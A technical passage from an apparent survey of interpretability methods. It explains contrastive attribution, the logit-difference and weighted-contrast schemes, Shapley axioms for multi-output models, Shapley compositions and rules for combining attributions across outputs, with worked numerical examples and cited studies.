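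Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP are all linear in the target, so subtracting the two classes' attributions gives the attribution of $z_1 - z_2$, as in $(3, 1) - (3, -1) = (0, 2)$. This doesn't work for saliency maps. Both classes have the map $(3, 1)$, so subtracting them gives $(0, 0)$, whereas the saliency of $z_1 - z_2$ is $(0, 2)$. The safe order is to subtract the outputs first and then attribute, which also takes only one backward pass.

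An early demonstration used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Plain LRP gave the same map for both classes, covering both animals. The paper's contrastive versions of LRP highlighted only the zebra when the target was "zebra".

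### A log-probability is a contrast with every other class

A single difference ignores all rivals but one. The log-probability includes them all, as we can see by taking class $t$ out of the sum in its gradient:

$$\nabla\log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_j p_j\nabla z_j = (1-p_t)\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}p_s\nabla z_s.$$

Dividing the last sum by $1-p_t$ turns it into an average:

$$\nabla\log p_t = (1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla z_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}.$$

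The weights $\alpha_s$ sum to one, and each is the probability of class $s$ given that the answer isn't $t$. An ordinary log-probability gradient therefore already contrasts class $t$ with the other classes, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The expression in brackets is the gradient of the log-odds of class $t$.

For class 1 of the running example, the weights on classes 2 and 3 are 0.881 and 0.119, so the weighted average of their gradients is $(2.642, -0.881)$. Subtracting it from $(3, 1)$ gives about $(0.358, 1.881)$, which matches the log-odds gradient in the previous section.

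Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed the bracketed expression as an explanation method, which they call *weighted contrast*. They showed that for gradients it is equivalent, up to a positive factor, to explaining $p_t$ itself. They compared it with two older schemes: mean contrast, which gives all rivals equal weight, and max contrast, which uses only the rival with the highest logit. The schemes differ considerably even on two features:

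| Contrast for class 1 | Weights on classes 2 and 3 | Attribution (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Max contrast (class 2) | 1, 0 | (0, 2) |
| Class 3 alone | 0, 1 | (3, 1) |
| Mean contrast | 0.5, 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Weighted contrast | 0.881, 0.119 | (0.358, 1.881) |

On photographs of 200 bird species, mean contrast gave almost the same Grad-CAM maps as the plain logit, because averaging over the other 199 species left little to subtract. With max contrast, the maps for the two most likely species were exact negatives of each other, and the third most likely species was left out.

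Wang and Wang also extend the equivalence to integrated gradients. They argue that in ReLU networks without bias terms, integrated gradients from a zero baseline reduces to gradient times input. This is true of the logits, which scale with the input, but the softmax doesn't preserve the scaling. The running example meets their condition, yet integrated gradients on $p_1$ gives $(0.186, 0.347)$, so $a$ has about half the score of $b$, compared with about a fifth in the weighted contrast. The identity holds at each point on the path from the baseline but not for the total, because the weights $\alpha_s$ change along the path.

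One can also build a contrast from a training loss. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, backpropagate the cross-entropy loss with the foil as the label and use the resulting gradients in Grad-CAM. With foil $s$ the loss is $-\log p_s$, whose gradient is

$$\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j - \nabla z_s.$$

When the model is nearly certain of $t$, the sum is close to $\nabla z_t$, and the whole expression is close to the gradient of $z_t - z_s$. With class 2 as the foil, the running example gives $(-0.048, 1.750)$, which is close to $(0, 2)$. When the model is less certain, the method explains why the answer wasn't $s$, whatever else it might have been. For a spoonbill with "flamingo" as the foil, the map highlighted the neck, while plain Grad-CAM had highlighted the body.

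Prabhushankar and colleagues apply the same idea to a network that rates image quality with one number, using the squared error $(f-Q)^2$ for a foil score $Q$. Its gradient is $2(f-Q)\nabla f$, so changing $Q$ can only rescale the map or flip its sign. They still report different regions for different foil scores, probably because their network rates an image patch by patch, so the difference from $Q$ varies across patches.

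### Tests on images

To test whether weighted contrast finds the pixels that distinguish similar classes, Wang and Wang split each Grad-CAM map into pixels that support a class and pixels that oppose it. They kept one group, blurred the other, and measured the class's share of the probability of the top two classes. They used only images on which the second class had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on the bird photographs with their own code. The results for the second most likely species, whose share was 0.29 before blurring, are similar in both studies:

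| Pixels kept | Logit map (Wang and Wang) | Weighted contrast (Wang and Wang) | Logit map (Eriksson and colleagues) | Weighted contrast (Eriksson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Opposing | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the pixels that the logit map marked as opposing the class raised the class's share about as much as keeping only the pixels marked as supporting it. The map located the bird, which is evidence for both species, but didn't distinguish between them.

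Eriksson and colleagues object that the comparison favours weighted contrast. Every test scores a method by the class probability, so a method that starts from the probability should be expected to beat the same method started from the logit. The objection is even stronger for this test, because the share is a function of the difference between the top two logits. It applies as well to the other main experiment, in which Wang and Wang nudged the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet images in the direction of each explanation's sign. Following the gradient of a probability raises the probability almost by construction. In the repeat, the plain logit gradient did best at raising the logit. (Eriksson and colleagues also had to correct an equation and triple the published size of the nudge before they could repeat the experiment.)

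I think the objection is right about the ranking of the methods, though the table is still useful. Someone who reads a logit map as showing what separates two similar birds will often be wrong, and the blurring test measures how wrong. Wang and Wang conclude only that logit maps are better for locating objects and probability maps for distinguishing classes, and that the choice depends on the purpose.

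The advantage of weighted contrast shrinks when no other class is nearly as probable as the top one. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on images where the second class had a probability below 0.1. When they kept the supporting pixels, the top class's share was 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with weighted contrast.

### Contrasting one word with another

A language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a word's logit combines evidence about grammar, topic and meaning. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input gives most of the credit to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When "barking" is contrasted with the foil "crying", "dog" stands out, whereas the foil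 "walking" makes "stop" stand out.

They adapted three methods by replacing the output $q(y_t\mid x)$ for the predicted word with its difference from the output for the foil $y_f$. An input word is a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, and one version takes the sum of the absolute values:

$$S_i = \big\|\nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t\mid x) - q(y_f\mid x)\big)\big\|_1.$$

The other two are gradient times input and erasure, which is occlusion of one word at a time.

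To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which one known word determines the grammatical choice. For instance, in "Katherine can't help herself", "Katherine" rules out "himself". They scored each method by the average of one over the rank it gave to the deciding word. On GPT-2, contrast raised the gradient method's score for such pronouns from 0.478 to 0.809. But in sentences like "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the deciding word comes right before the choice, contrast cut the score of gradient times input from 0.984 to 0.507. This drop isn't clear evidence against contrast, because a method that tends to rank the preceding word highly will do well on such sentences for the wrong reason. For most methods, contrast helped more when the deciding word was further away.

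They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, collecting 4,000 guesses. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Making the explanations contrastive raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with gradient times input, and from 63.1% to 64.6% with erasure. The estimated effect of 1.5 percentage points had a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. On the half of the examples where GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, accuracy with either contrastive method was 52.3%, barely better than guessing. The students found the contrastive explanations useful more often, by a wide margin for erasure (65% against 47%). However, the task suits contrastive explanations because it asks for a choice between two words, which is what they explain.

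Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found much less difference between plain and contrastive LRP scores on text classification. They trained three families of language models to assign short biographies to five medical professions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. On two-way sentiment classification it was above 0.99. Human annotators marked about half as many words when asked for a contrastive explanation, such as why someone was a nurse rather than a physician, but the two kinds of model explanation matched the human choices about equally well.

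Unlike the other two models, T5 produces the profession as a word from its whole vocabulary, which may be why contrast changed its explanations most. Eberle and colleagues also found that the plain and contrastive explanations were more alike when the model was more certain, in line with what Eriksson and colleagues saw on the birds. Contrast therefore looks most useful for models that choose among many similar outputs.

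### Attribution to internal components

Researchers who attribute a language model's output to its internal parts, as well as to its input words, often use the logit difference because, like a single logit, it splits into a sum of contributions. If $h$ is the model's final internal vector and $w_t$ is the vector of output weights for word $t$, then

$$z_t - z_s = h^\top(w_t - w_s).$$

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, $h$ is the sum of the vectors its layers add, apart from a final rescaling. Each layer's direct contribution is the dot product of its vector with $w_t - w_s$. A component that raised the scores of all "-ing" words equally would contribute zero to the contrast between "barking" and "walking".

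Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. They project the model's internal representation onto a space that keeps only what separates the predicted class from the foil, the class it is compared with. They then intervene on an input feature and measure how the choice between the two classes changes.

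In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study errors on standard benchmarks using the logit difference between a wrong word (the target) and a right one (the foil). They trace this difference back through the layers with a version of LRP, and say that the contrast removes shared computation unrelated to the error. In one case, a user had banned commas, but Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they used, wrote one anyway. With " and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in the larger Qwen3-4B, not in Qwen3-0.6B.

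Tracing the layers helped when the input scores were unclear. The same small model once began a reply with "First" when it should have begun with a double angle bracket. Evidence for the bracket overtook evidence for "First" at layer 16, but later layers added more evidence for "First", which finished 5.25 ahead. Tracing the layers still left many of the errors in mathematics unexplained.

### Who chooses the foil

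A contrastive explanation requires the user to choose a second output, called the foil, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of the first. In the running example, the attribution for class 1 is $(0, 2)$ against class 2 and $(3, 1)$ against class 3. The second most likely output is a convenient foil, but it may not match the user's question. When the model is wrong, the natural foil is the correct output, even if the model gave it a very low probability.

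For generated text, even the correct answer may not provide a usable foil. Tan and colleagues located the earliest word at which a response went wrong, then took as the foil the highest-ranked alternative that corrected the response. They also required the wrong word's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which made the wrong word at least 2.7 times as likely. Only 17% to 41% of the errors, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair of wrong word and foil. In the rest, no single wrong word had a clear replacement, or the model still failed after the replacement.

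A foil with negligible probability adds little. In the running example, class 3 has a constant logit, so contrasting class 1 with it just returns the attribution of $z_1$. Prabhushankar and colleagues found much the same with a photograph of a bull mastiff. For most of the 999 possible ImageNet foils, including "golf ball" and "minibus", the map highlighted the dog's face. Only a similar breed, the boxer, moved the emphasis to the snout. Yin and Neubig likewise found that foils fall into groups. When they clustered 10,000 possible foils for "he" by their explanations, "she", "her" and "herself" were in the same cluster. So a user may need to look at far fewer contrasts than there are outputs.

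Weighted contrast gives a class little weight only if it is unlikely relative to the other rivals, so a class with a very low probability can still dominate. If both features in the running example triple, class 2 has a probability of only 0.25%, yet its weight rises to 0.998 and the contrast becomes about $(0.007, 1.998)$. The explanation then makes class 2 look like a close competitor when it isn't. The gradient of $\log p_1$ is nearly zero here, but rescaling it for display hides that.

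### Evidence that both classes share

A feature with a contrastive attribution of zero can still affect the model's output. Removing $a$ from the explicand leaves the ratio of class 1's probability to class 2's unchanged at 7.4, but it lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.867 to 0.665 and raises that of class 3 from 0.016 to 0.245. Feature $a$ is evidence against class 3, which the contrast between classes 1 and 2 omits by design.

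Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, try to recover such evidence by showing both halves of the subtraction. They automatically extract ten recurring patterns per class, called *concepts*, from a layer near the end of an image classifier. They then apply integrated gradients to the logit difference and split each concept's score into its effect on the target logit and the negative of its effect on the foil logit. In the running example, the two parts are $3$ and $-3$ for $a$, and $1$ and $1$ for $b$.

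For beagle against English foxhound, which their classifier often confuses, several concepts raised both logits and largely cancelled. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, a less similar dog, more of the beagle concepts favoured the beagle. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts changed the logit difference more than removing two random ones. (The score here is again the quantity that the method explains, so this is a check on the ranking and not independent support for contrast.)

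The split brings back the problem of shifted logits, a weakness that Visser and colleagues don't discuss. Adding $-3a$ to every logit of the running example, as before, changes the two parts for $a$ from $3$ and $-3$ to $0$ and $0$.

A safer way to recover $a$ is to contrast classes 1 and 2 together with class 3, using the target $\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{p_3}$. Its gradient at the explicand is about $(3, 0.76)$, which restores the importance of $a$ and doesn't change under a shift. Visser and colleagues use this kind of group score in another test to compare all dogs with everything else. Altering the two concepts that ranked highest for beagle against foxhound also changed the score for "dog", so even those concepts carried evidence that the two breeds share.

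## Attributing every output and combining the results

A contrastive explanation covers two outputs, or two groups of outputs, and somebody still has to pick them. One way around the choice is to attribute every output and keep all the results. For $n$ features and $m$ outputs they form a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $A_{ki}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ when the explanation target is output $k$. For the two-feature classifier, integrated gradients from the zero baseline gives:

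| Output | a | b | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| z2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| z3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p1 | 0.186 | 0.347 | 0.533 |
| p2 | 0.104 | −0.320 | −0.216 |
| p3 | −0.290 | −0.028 | −0.317 |

Each row is complete for its own output. The columns show how each feature moves probability between classes. Feature $b$ moves it to class 1, mostly from class 2, while $a$ moves it from class 3 to classes 1 and 2. Contrasts between outputs need no separate attribution, since they are the differences between rows.

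A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so for a thousand classes the attribution matrix holds about 150 million numbers, which is too many for a person to read.

### What the full matrix costs

With gradients, each backward pass fills one row of the Jacobian. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), a pass takes at most about four times as many operations as evaluating the model. *Forward mode* starts from one feature and carries its derivative through the network alongside the ordinary computation, so each pass fills one column, which holds the effect of that feature on every output. The time for the full Jacobian therefore grows with $m$ in backward mode and with $n$ in forward mode, as *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) explains.

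The PyTorch tutorial *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more* times both modes. Computing the Jacobian of a small function with 32 inputs and 2,048 outputs took 0.72 milliseconds in forward mode and 8.44 in backward mode. With the sizes swapped, forward mode took 6.97 milliseconds and backward mode 0.47. Image classifiers have far more pixels than classes, so backward mode suits them. Path methods still require a lot of computation, since integrated gradients with 50 points on the path needs 50 backward passes for one class and 50,000 for a thousand. Memory is less of a problem, because all the backward passes at a given point can use the same stored intermediate values. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) puts the memory requirement far below the time requirement.

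Perturbation-based methods don't have this problem, because the model calls needed for one row already give the whole matrix. The SHAP software library accepts a model that returns one column per output. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation of another implementation, lists a default of $2n + 2048$ altered inputs, whatever the number of outputs. Each output needs its own regression, but the regressions use the same on-off patterns and weights and differ only in the recorded values.

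Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a general result that explains this sharing. They consider methods that are linear in the target and also continuous, meaning that a small change to the target everywhere can only change the scores a little. For continuous models on a bounded range of inputs, every such method is an integral of the model's output:

$$A_{ki} = \int f_k(u)\,d\mu_{i,x}(u).$$

The measure $\mu_{i,x}$ assigns a positive or negative weight to each input $u$. It depends on the explicand and the feature but not on the output. For occlusion, it puts weight $+1$ on the explicand and $-1$ on the explicand without feature $i$, so the same two model calls are enough to attribute every output $k$. Gradients don't satisfy the continuity condition, because a tiny ripple in a function can have a steep slope, but they are linear in the target.

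### What the Shapley axioms allow

In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved that a Shapley-style method can't take the connection between related outputs into account without giving up one of the Shapley value's usual properties. For example, if a model predicts a patient's age and metabolic risk together, a doctor might hope for an attribution that reflects how the two are related, but a method that keeps all the usual properties can't provide one.

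Let the payoff $\nu(S)$ be a vector with one entry per output, and let each feature receive a vector $\phi_i$. Biccari and colleagues require four things:

- **Efficiency:** the vectors $\phi_i$ sum to the payoff for all features together. This is completeness for every output at once.
- **Symmetry:** two features with the same effect in every situation receive the same vector.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the payoff receives the zero vector.
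- **Additivity:** the attribution of a weighted sum of payoffs is the weighted sum of their attributions.

They prove that the only rule satisfying all four axioms is to compute the ordinary Shapley value of each output and stack the results. Symmetry and the dummy axiom do not obviously prevent a rule from moving credit from one output to another, but the short proof shows that the four axioms together do.

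It begins with very simple payoffs called *unanimity games*. Pick a group of features $T$ and an output $k$. The payoff is one unit of output $k$ if every feature in $T$ is present, and zero otherwise. A feature outside $T$ never changes this payoff, so by the dummy axiom it receives nothing. The features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all receive the same vector $\alpha$. Efficiency then requires

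$$|T|\,\alpha = e_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{e_k}{|T|},$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Nothing is left over for any other output. Every payoff function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so additivity extends the conclusion to all of them.

For the two-feature classifier, adding $a$ alone to the baseline changes the three class probabilities by $(0.155, 0.155, -0.309)$, and adding $b$ alone changes them by $(0.332, -0.243, -0.089)$. Adding both changes them by the sum of these changes plus a remainder of $(0.047, -0.127, 0.080)$. For each class, the remainder is the coefficient of the unanimity game on the pair, and each feature has to receive half of it.

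One rule that mixes outputs divides the total change in the logits, $(4, 2, 0)$, between $a$ and $b$ in proportion to the lengths of their columns, $(3, 3, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. The lengths are in the ratio 3 to 1, so $a$ receives $(3, 1.5, 0)$ and $b$ receives $(1, 0.5, 0)$. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not additivity. It also credits $b$ with raising the logit of class 2, which $b$ actually lowers. A rule that adds half of class 2's attributions to class 1's would keep additivity but break efficiency, because the scores for class 1 would sum to 5 instead of 4. A rule that mixes outputs and keeps both additivity and efficiency would have to credit features that have no effect or treat interchangeable features differently, and few users would want either.

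Biccari and colleagues call this result conditional. Someone who doesn't need efficiency for the whole vector, or who is willing to rank the outputs by importance, can still build a joint attribution. Attributing contrasts between outputs, or weighted sums of them, is also compatible with the axioms because the Shapley formula is linear. Applying a fixed matrix to the outputs before attribution gives the same result as applying it to the columns of $A$ afterwards.

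The paper also contains an experiment on 15,931 samples with 75 measurements each, mostly from blood tests. After dropping strongly correlated inputs, Biccari and colleagues trained one network to predict age, sex and MetSCORE, an index of metabolic risk. They also trained three separate networks for the same quantities. They then computed approximate SHAP values for both versions and compared how important each feature was to each output:

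| Output | Joint network | Separate network | Cosine similarity of importances | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² 0.621 | R² 0.653 | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | R² 0.812 | R² 0.817 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 94.85% correct | 94.98% correct | 0.974 | 0.864 |

Training the joint network took 89 seconds, compared with 249 for the three separate ones. The joint network was somewhat less accurate on age, but its explanations were much the same.

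This is useful, but it doesn't test the theorem, which concerns the rows of one model's matrix, not agreement between two different networks. The SHAP values are also approximate, because Biccari and colleagues computed them with DeepExplainer, a fast approximation for neural networks, using 100 samples as the reference. Some of the disagreement may therefore be approximation error, and an error common to both networks would make them look more alike than they are.

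They explain the agreement by a second result, that the SHAP values of two models can differ by at most twice the largest difference between the models' outputs. But both networks' age predictions are typically off by about 8 years, so the two could differ by several years on some patients. The bound would then allow quite different attributions, so the observed agreement is closer than the bound guarantees.

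### Contributions that are themselves distributions

The theorem takes for granted that contributions combine by ordinary addition. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, change that assumption for classifiers. They "add" two probability distributions by multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to one:

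$$p \oplus q = \frac{(p_1q_1,\ \dots,\ p_mq_m)}{\sum_j p_jq_j}.$$

The operation comes from the *Aitchison geometry*, which statisticians use for proportions, where only the ratios between parts matter. The same operation combines a prior with a likelihood in Bayes' rule. A feature's contribution is then a probability distribution, which Noé and colleagues call a *Shapley composition*. A feature with no effect gets the uniform distribution.

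In the two-feature classifier, the baseline prediction is uniform. Feature $a$ contributes $(0.488, 0.488, 0.024)$ and feature $b$ contributes $(0.665, 0.090, 0.245)$. Multiplying these class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives the prediction, $(0.867, 0.117, 0.016)$. Noé and colleagues prove that this attribution method is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency under the new addition.

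This is consistent with Biccari and colleagues, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. A Shapley composition amounts to the column of Shapley values for the logits with the column's mean subtracted. The column for $a$ changes from $(3, 3, 0)$ to $(1, 1, -2)$, and the column for $b$ stays at $(1, -1, 0)$ because its mean is already zero. Subtracting the mean also removes the same term added to every logit, so the contributions depend only on the probabilities.

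Noé and colleagues object to the usual practice of explaining the log-odds of each class separately, because the intermediate results needn't be probability distributions. The effect is small in the running example. Adding the Shapley values of $a$ to the baseline log-odds of the three classes and converting back gives "probabilities" of 0.555, 0.444 and 0.024, which sum to 1.024. Attributing the probabilities directly keeps the total across classes at one, but a partial sum for a single class can still fall below zero or rise above one.

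They also say that explaining the classes one by one requires a separate run for each class. This overstates the number of model calls needed, since one set of altered inputs can be used for all the classes.

Noé and colleagues summarise each contribution by its length in the Aitchison geometry, which is the norm of the column after subtracting the mean. On the Iris data, which has four measurements per flower and three species, they explained a prediction for one versicolor flower. The lengths were 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The cosine similarity between the two petal contributions was about 0.99, so they moved the distribution in nearly the same direction. Petal length had almost no effect in the direction of virginica. The lengths alone don't show these directions, so Noé and colleagues also report angles and plot the contributions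 as arrows. With more than four classes, they can plot only part of the space at a time.

In the running example, the lengths are 2.45 for $a$ and 1.41 for $b$, even though $b$ matters more to the probability of class 1. Most of the length for $a$ comes from its effect on class 3, which has a probability of 1.6%. The geometry depends only on ratios between probabilities, so lowering a probability from 2% to 1% counts as much as lowering it from 80% to about 66%, if the other classes keep their ratios to one another. A classifier with a thousand classes has hundreds of very unlikely ones, which could easily dominate the length.

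### From a column to one score

A heat map needs one number per feature, so at some point each column has to collapse. There are several ways to do it, shown here for the matrix at the start of this section:

| Rule | Score of feature i | Logits (a, b) | Probabilities (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | $\sum_k A_{ki}$ | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Probability weights | $\sum_k p_k(x)\,A_{ki}$ | (2.952, 0.750) | (0.169, 0.263) |
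| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_k \lvert A_{ki}\rvert$ | (6, 2) | (0.580, 0.694) |
| Norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k A_{ki}^2}$ | (4.24, 1.41) | (0.360, 0.473) |

Plain addition can cancel out the effects of a feature that matters, as the equal-weights row shows. On the logits, $b$ gets zero because it raises class 1 exactly as much as it lowers class 2, yet removing $b$ would cut the probability of class 1 from 0.867 to 0.488. Taking the norm of the same column, $(1, -1, 0)$, gives $b$ a score of 1.41 instead.

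On probabilities the cancellation is total, and it happens in every classifier. The probabilities sum to one at every input, so for a linear method the sum of their attributions is the attribution of a constant:

$$\sum_k A_{ki} = \text{attribution}_i\Big(\sum_k p_k\Big) = \text{attribution}_i(1) = 0.$$

Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP are linear and give every feature of a constant function a score of 0. (RISE is also linear, but it gives every feature a score of 1 when the function always equals 1.) Probabilities sum to 1, so with the first four methods, adding the same number to every output's weight doesn't change the combined scores. For example, weights of $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, -1, -1)$ give identical scores.

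The example in the Seldon documentation contains a near-cancellation of this kind. The model has three classes and four features, and the first feature's SHAP values on the log-odds of the classes are 0.834, −0.715 and −0.130. According to the documentation, the combined ranking comes from summing the arrays for the separate classes, which would give this feature −0.011 and put it third. But the printed score is 1.679, the sum of the absolute values, which puts it first. A comment in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* also defines importance as an average absolute value, so the software evidently uses absolute values, as it should, and the documentation describes the method loosely.

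#### Weighted sums

Any fixed weights $w_k$ can go inside or outside a linear method:

$$\sum_k w_k A_{ki} = \text{attribution}_i\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k\Big).$$

So one can take the weighted sum of the outputs first and attribute that single number, without computing the matrix. For gradients, this is a vector-Jacobian product, which takes one backward pass. The scores satisfy efficiency for the weighted sum. This is weaker than efficiency for the whole vector, but it is enough for a user who only needs that sum.

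The identity can fail in software. By default, Seldon's implementation uses a penalised regression to select features when it samples fewer than a fifth of the possible feature subsets. It can select different features for different outputs, so the weighted sum of the separate explanations may not match the explanation of the weighted sum of the outputs.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, suggest weighting each class by its predicted probability. When one class has nearly all the probability, the result is close to the usual explanation of that class. When several classes are plausible, they argue, all of them should count. The weights are probabilities at the explicand, and they stay fixed while the input varies:

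$$\gamma(u) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,p_k(u).$$

Explaining this scalar target takes no more computation than explaining one class. Crabbé and van der Schaar then use the same construction for embeddings, taking the weights from the explicand's embedding.

For classifiers, however, the scores shrink in the cases that motivate the proposal. With two classes of probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the attributions are opposites, so the weighted score of each feature is $2p - 1$ times its score for the first class. At $p = 0.6$ only a fifth of the score remains, and at $p = 0.5$ every feature gets zero. With any number of classes, equal probabilities give equal weights, and the equally weighted attributions cancel. Rescaling the map for display would hide the shrinkage but couldn't recover scores that are all zero.

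Applying probability weights to the logits avoids this cancellation but runs into another problem. For gradients, the weighted average is

$$\sum_k p_k\nabla z_k = \nabla\log\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which is $(2.952, 0.750)$ in the running example. This is the part of the logit gradient that changes when someone adds a function to every logit. Weights on logits avoid the shift problem only if they sum to zero, as they do in a contrast, and probabilities sum to one.

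The probability-weighted gradients of the log-probabilities also sum to zero at every input, because $p_k\nabla\log p_k = \nabla p_k$ and the probabilities sum to one. Averaging the squared gradients instead avoids this cancellation and leads to weights from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how far a small change moves the whole distribution.

Probability weights come from the model, so the rule is also no longer additive across models. For two models $f$ and $g$, the score for $f + g$ includes terms that weight the attributions of one by the outputs of the other. Averaging the explanations of an ensemble's members this way will therefore give a different result from explaining the averaged ensemble.

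#### Absolute values and norms

Taking the sum of absolute values or the norm of a feature's attributions stops positive and negative entries from cancelling, so the result is zero only when the feature has zero attribution for every output. Both measures keep symmetry and the dummy axiom but lose additivity and efficiency. In the running example, the norms sum to 5.66, while the vector of logit changes, $(4, 2, 0)$, has length 4.47.

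They also don't commute with attribution. If we take the length of the logit vector as the target, integrated gradients gives $(4.02, 0.45)$, compared with $(4.24, 1.41)$ for the norms of the columns. $b$ loses two thirds of its score because its effects on the first two logits partly offset each other in the length of the vector. With absolute values, $b$ loses its whole score, since $|z_1| + |z_2| + |z_3|$ equals $6a$ near the explicand and its attribution is therefore $(6, 0)$ instead of $(6, 2)$.

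Computing the column norms therefore requires the full matrix or an estimate of it. For gradients, estimating the norms takes little compute. If $v$ is a vector of random signs, one backward pass gives $v^\top J$. The average square of its $i$-th entry over many draws of $v$ is the squared norm of column $i$, because the cross terms average to zero. For $b$, the entry is $v_1 - v_2$, which is 0 half of the time and $\pm 2$ otherwise, so the average square is 2, the squared norm of its column. A few dozen passes give a rough map, while an exact one takes a thousand.

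The norm has an advantage over the sum of absolute values when the output axes are arbitrary, as they are in an embedding, because rotating the axes doesn't change the norm. For example, a 45-degree rotation can change the column $(1, -1, 0)$ to $(1.41, 0, 0)$, which leaves the norm at 1.41 but reduces the sum of absolute values from 2 to 1.41.

Neither rule is reliable on raw logits. Adding $-3a$ to all three logits leaves every prediction the same, but it changes the column for $a$ from $(3, 3, 0)$ to $(0, 0, -3)$ and its norm from 4.24 to 3. Subtracting each column's mean first, as Noé and colleagues in effect do, fixes this problem.

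### Outputs in different units

Unlike logits or probabilities, the outputs of a regression model are often on different scales. In the data of Biccari and colleagues, the reported errors and R² values imply a standard deviation of about 13.5 years for age and 0.26 for MetSCORE. A norm or sum over both outputs would almost entirely reflect age.

Suppose one blood measurement raises the predicted age by 3 years and doesn't change MetSCORE, while another raises age by 1 year and MetSCORE by 0.2. The norms are 3 and 1.02, so the first measurement looks far more important. Dividing each output by its standard deviation changes the norms to 0.22 and 0.78, which reverses the ranking. Measuring age in centuries would also reverse it. Plain sums and fixed weights depend on the units too, because a weight of 1 on age in years is equivalent to a weight of 100 on age in centuries.

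Standardising removes the dependence on units, but it also treats one standard deviation of age as equal in importance to one of MetSCORE, and whether that is right is a medical question. Sometimes the user's purpose determines the weights. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of death with and without treatment. Weights of $1$ and $-1$ give the difference between the two outputs, which is the effect of the treatment and something a doctor would want to know. Both outputs are already in the same units.

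Related outputs cause trouble even after standardising, because two near-copies of the same quantity count twice in a sum and raise a norm by a factor of about 1.4. One can correct for units and overlap together by using the covariance matrix $C$ of the outputs across the data:

$$\text{score}_i = \sqrt{A_i^\top C^{-1} A_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the column for feature $i$. This score doesn't change when someone rescales the outputs or replaces them with other independent combinations of themselves. It does magnify small differences between outputs that nearly always move together, so a feature that pulls two such outputs slightly apart can outrank one that moves both of them a long way.

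## Explaining an embedding without labels

The coordinates of an embedding have no known meaning to guide the choice of weights, so most methods for embeddings measure how well the embedding of an altered input matches that of the explicand, the input being explained. They then attribute this similarity score to the features.

### Why single coordinates are poor targets

The axes of an embedding are often arbitrary. For example, the three logits of the two-feature classifier, $(3a+b,\ 3a-b,\ 0)$, could serve as an embedding that feeds a later linear layer. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees turns the embedding into about $(4.24a,\ -1.41b,\ 0)$. If the later layer's weights are then rotated in the same way, the network's output is unchanged. But the attribution of the first coordinate changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(4.24, 0)$, because that coordinate no longer depends on $b$.

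Some training methods do favour particular axes. An *autoencoder* uses one network, the encoder, to compress its input into an embedding, and another, the decoder, to reconstruct the input. *Disentangled* variational autoencoders add a training penalty of strength $\beta$ that pushes each coordinate to follow one independent cause of variation, such as the position or size of a shape. These models should be the most favourable case for attributing single coordinates.

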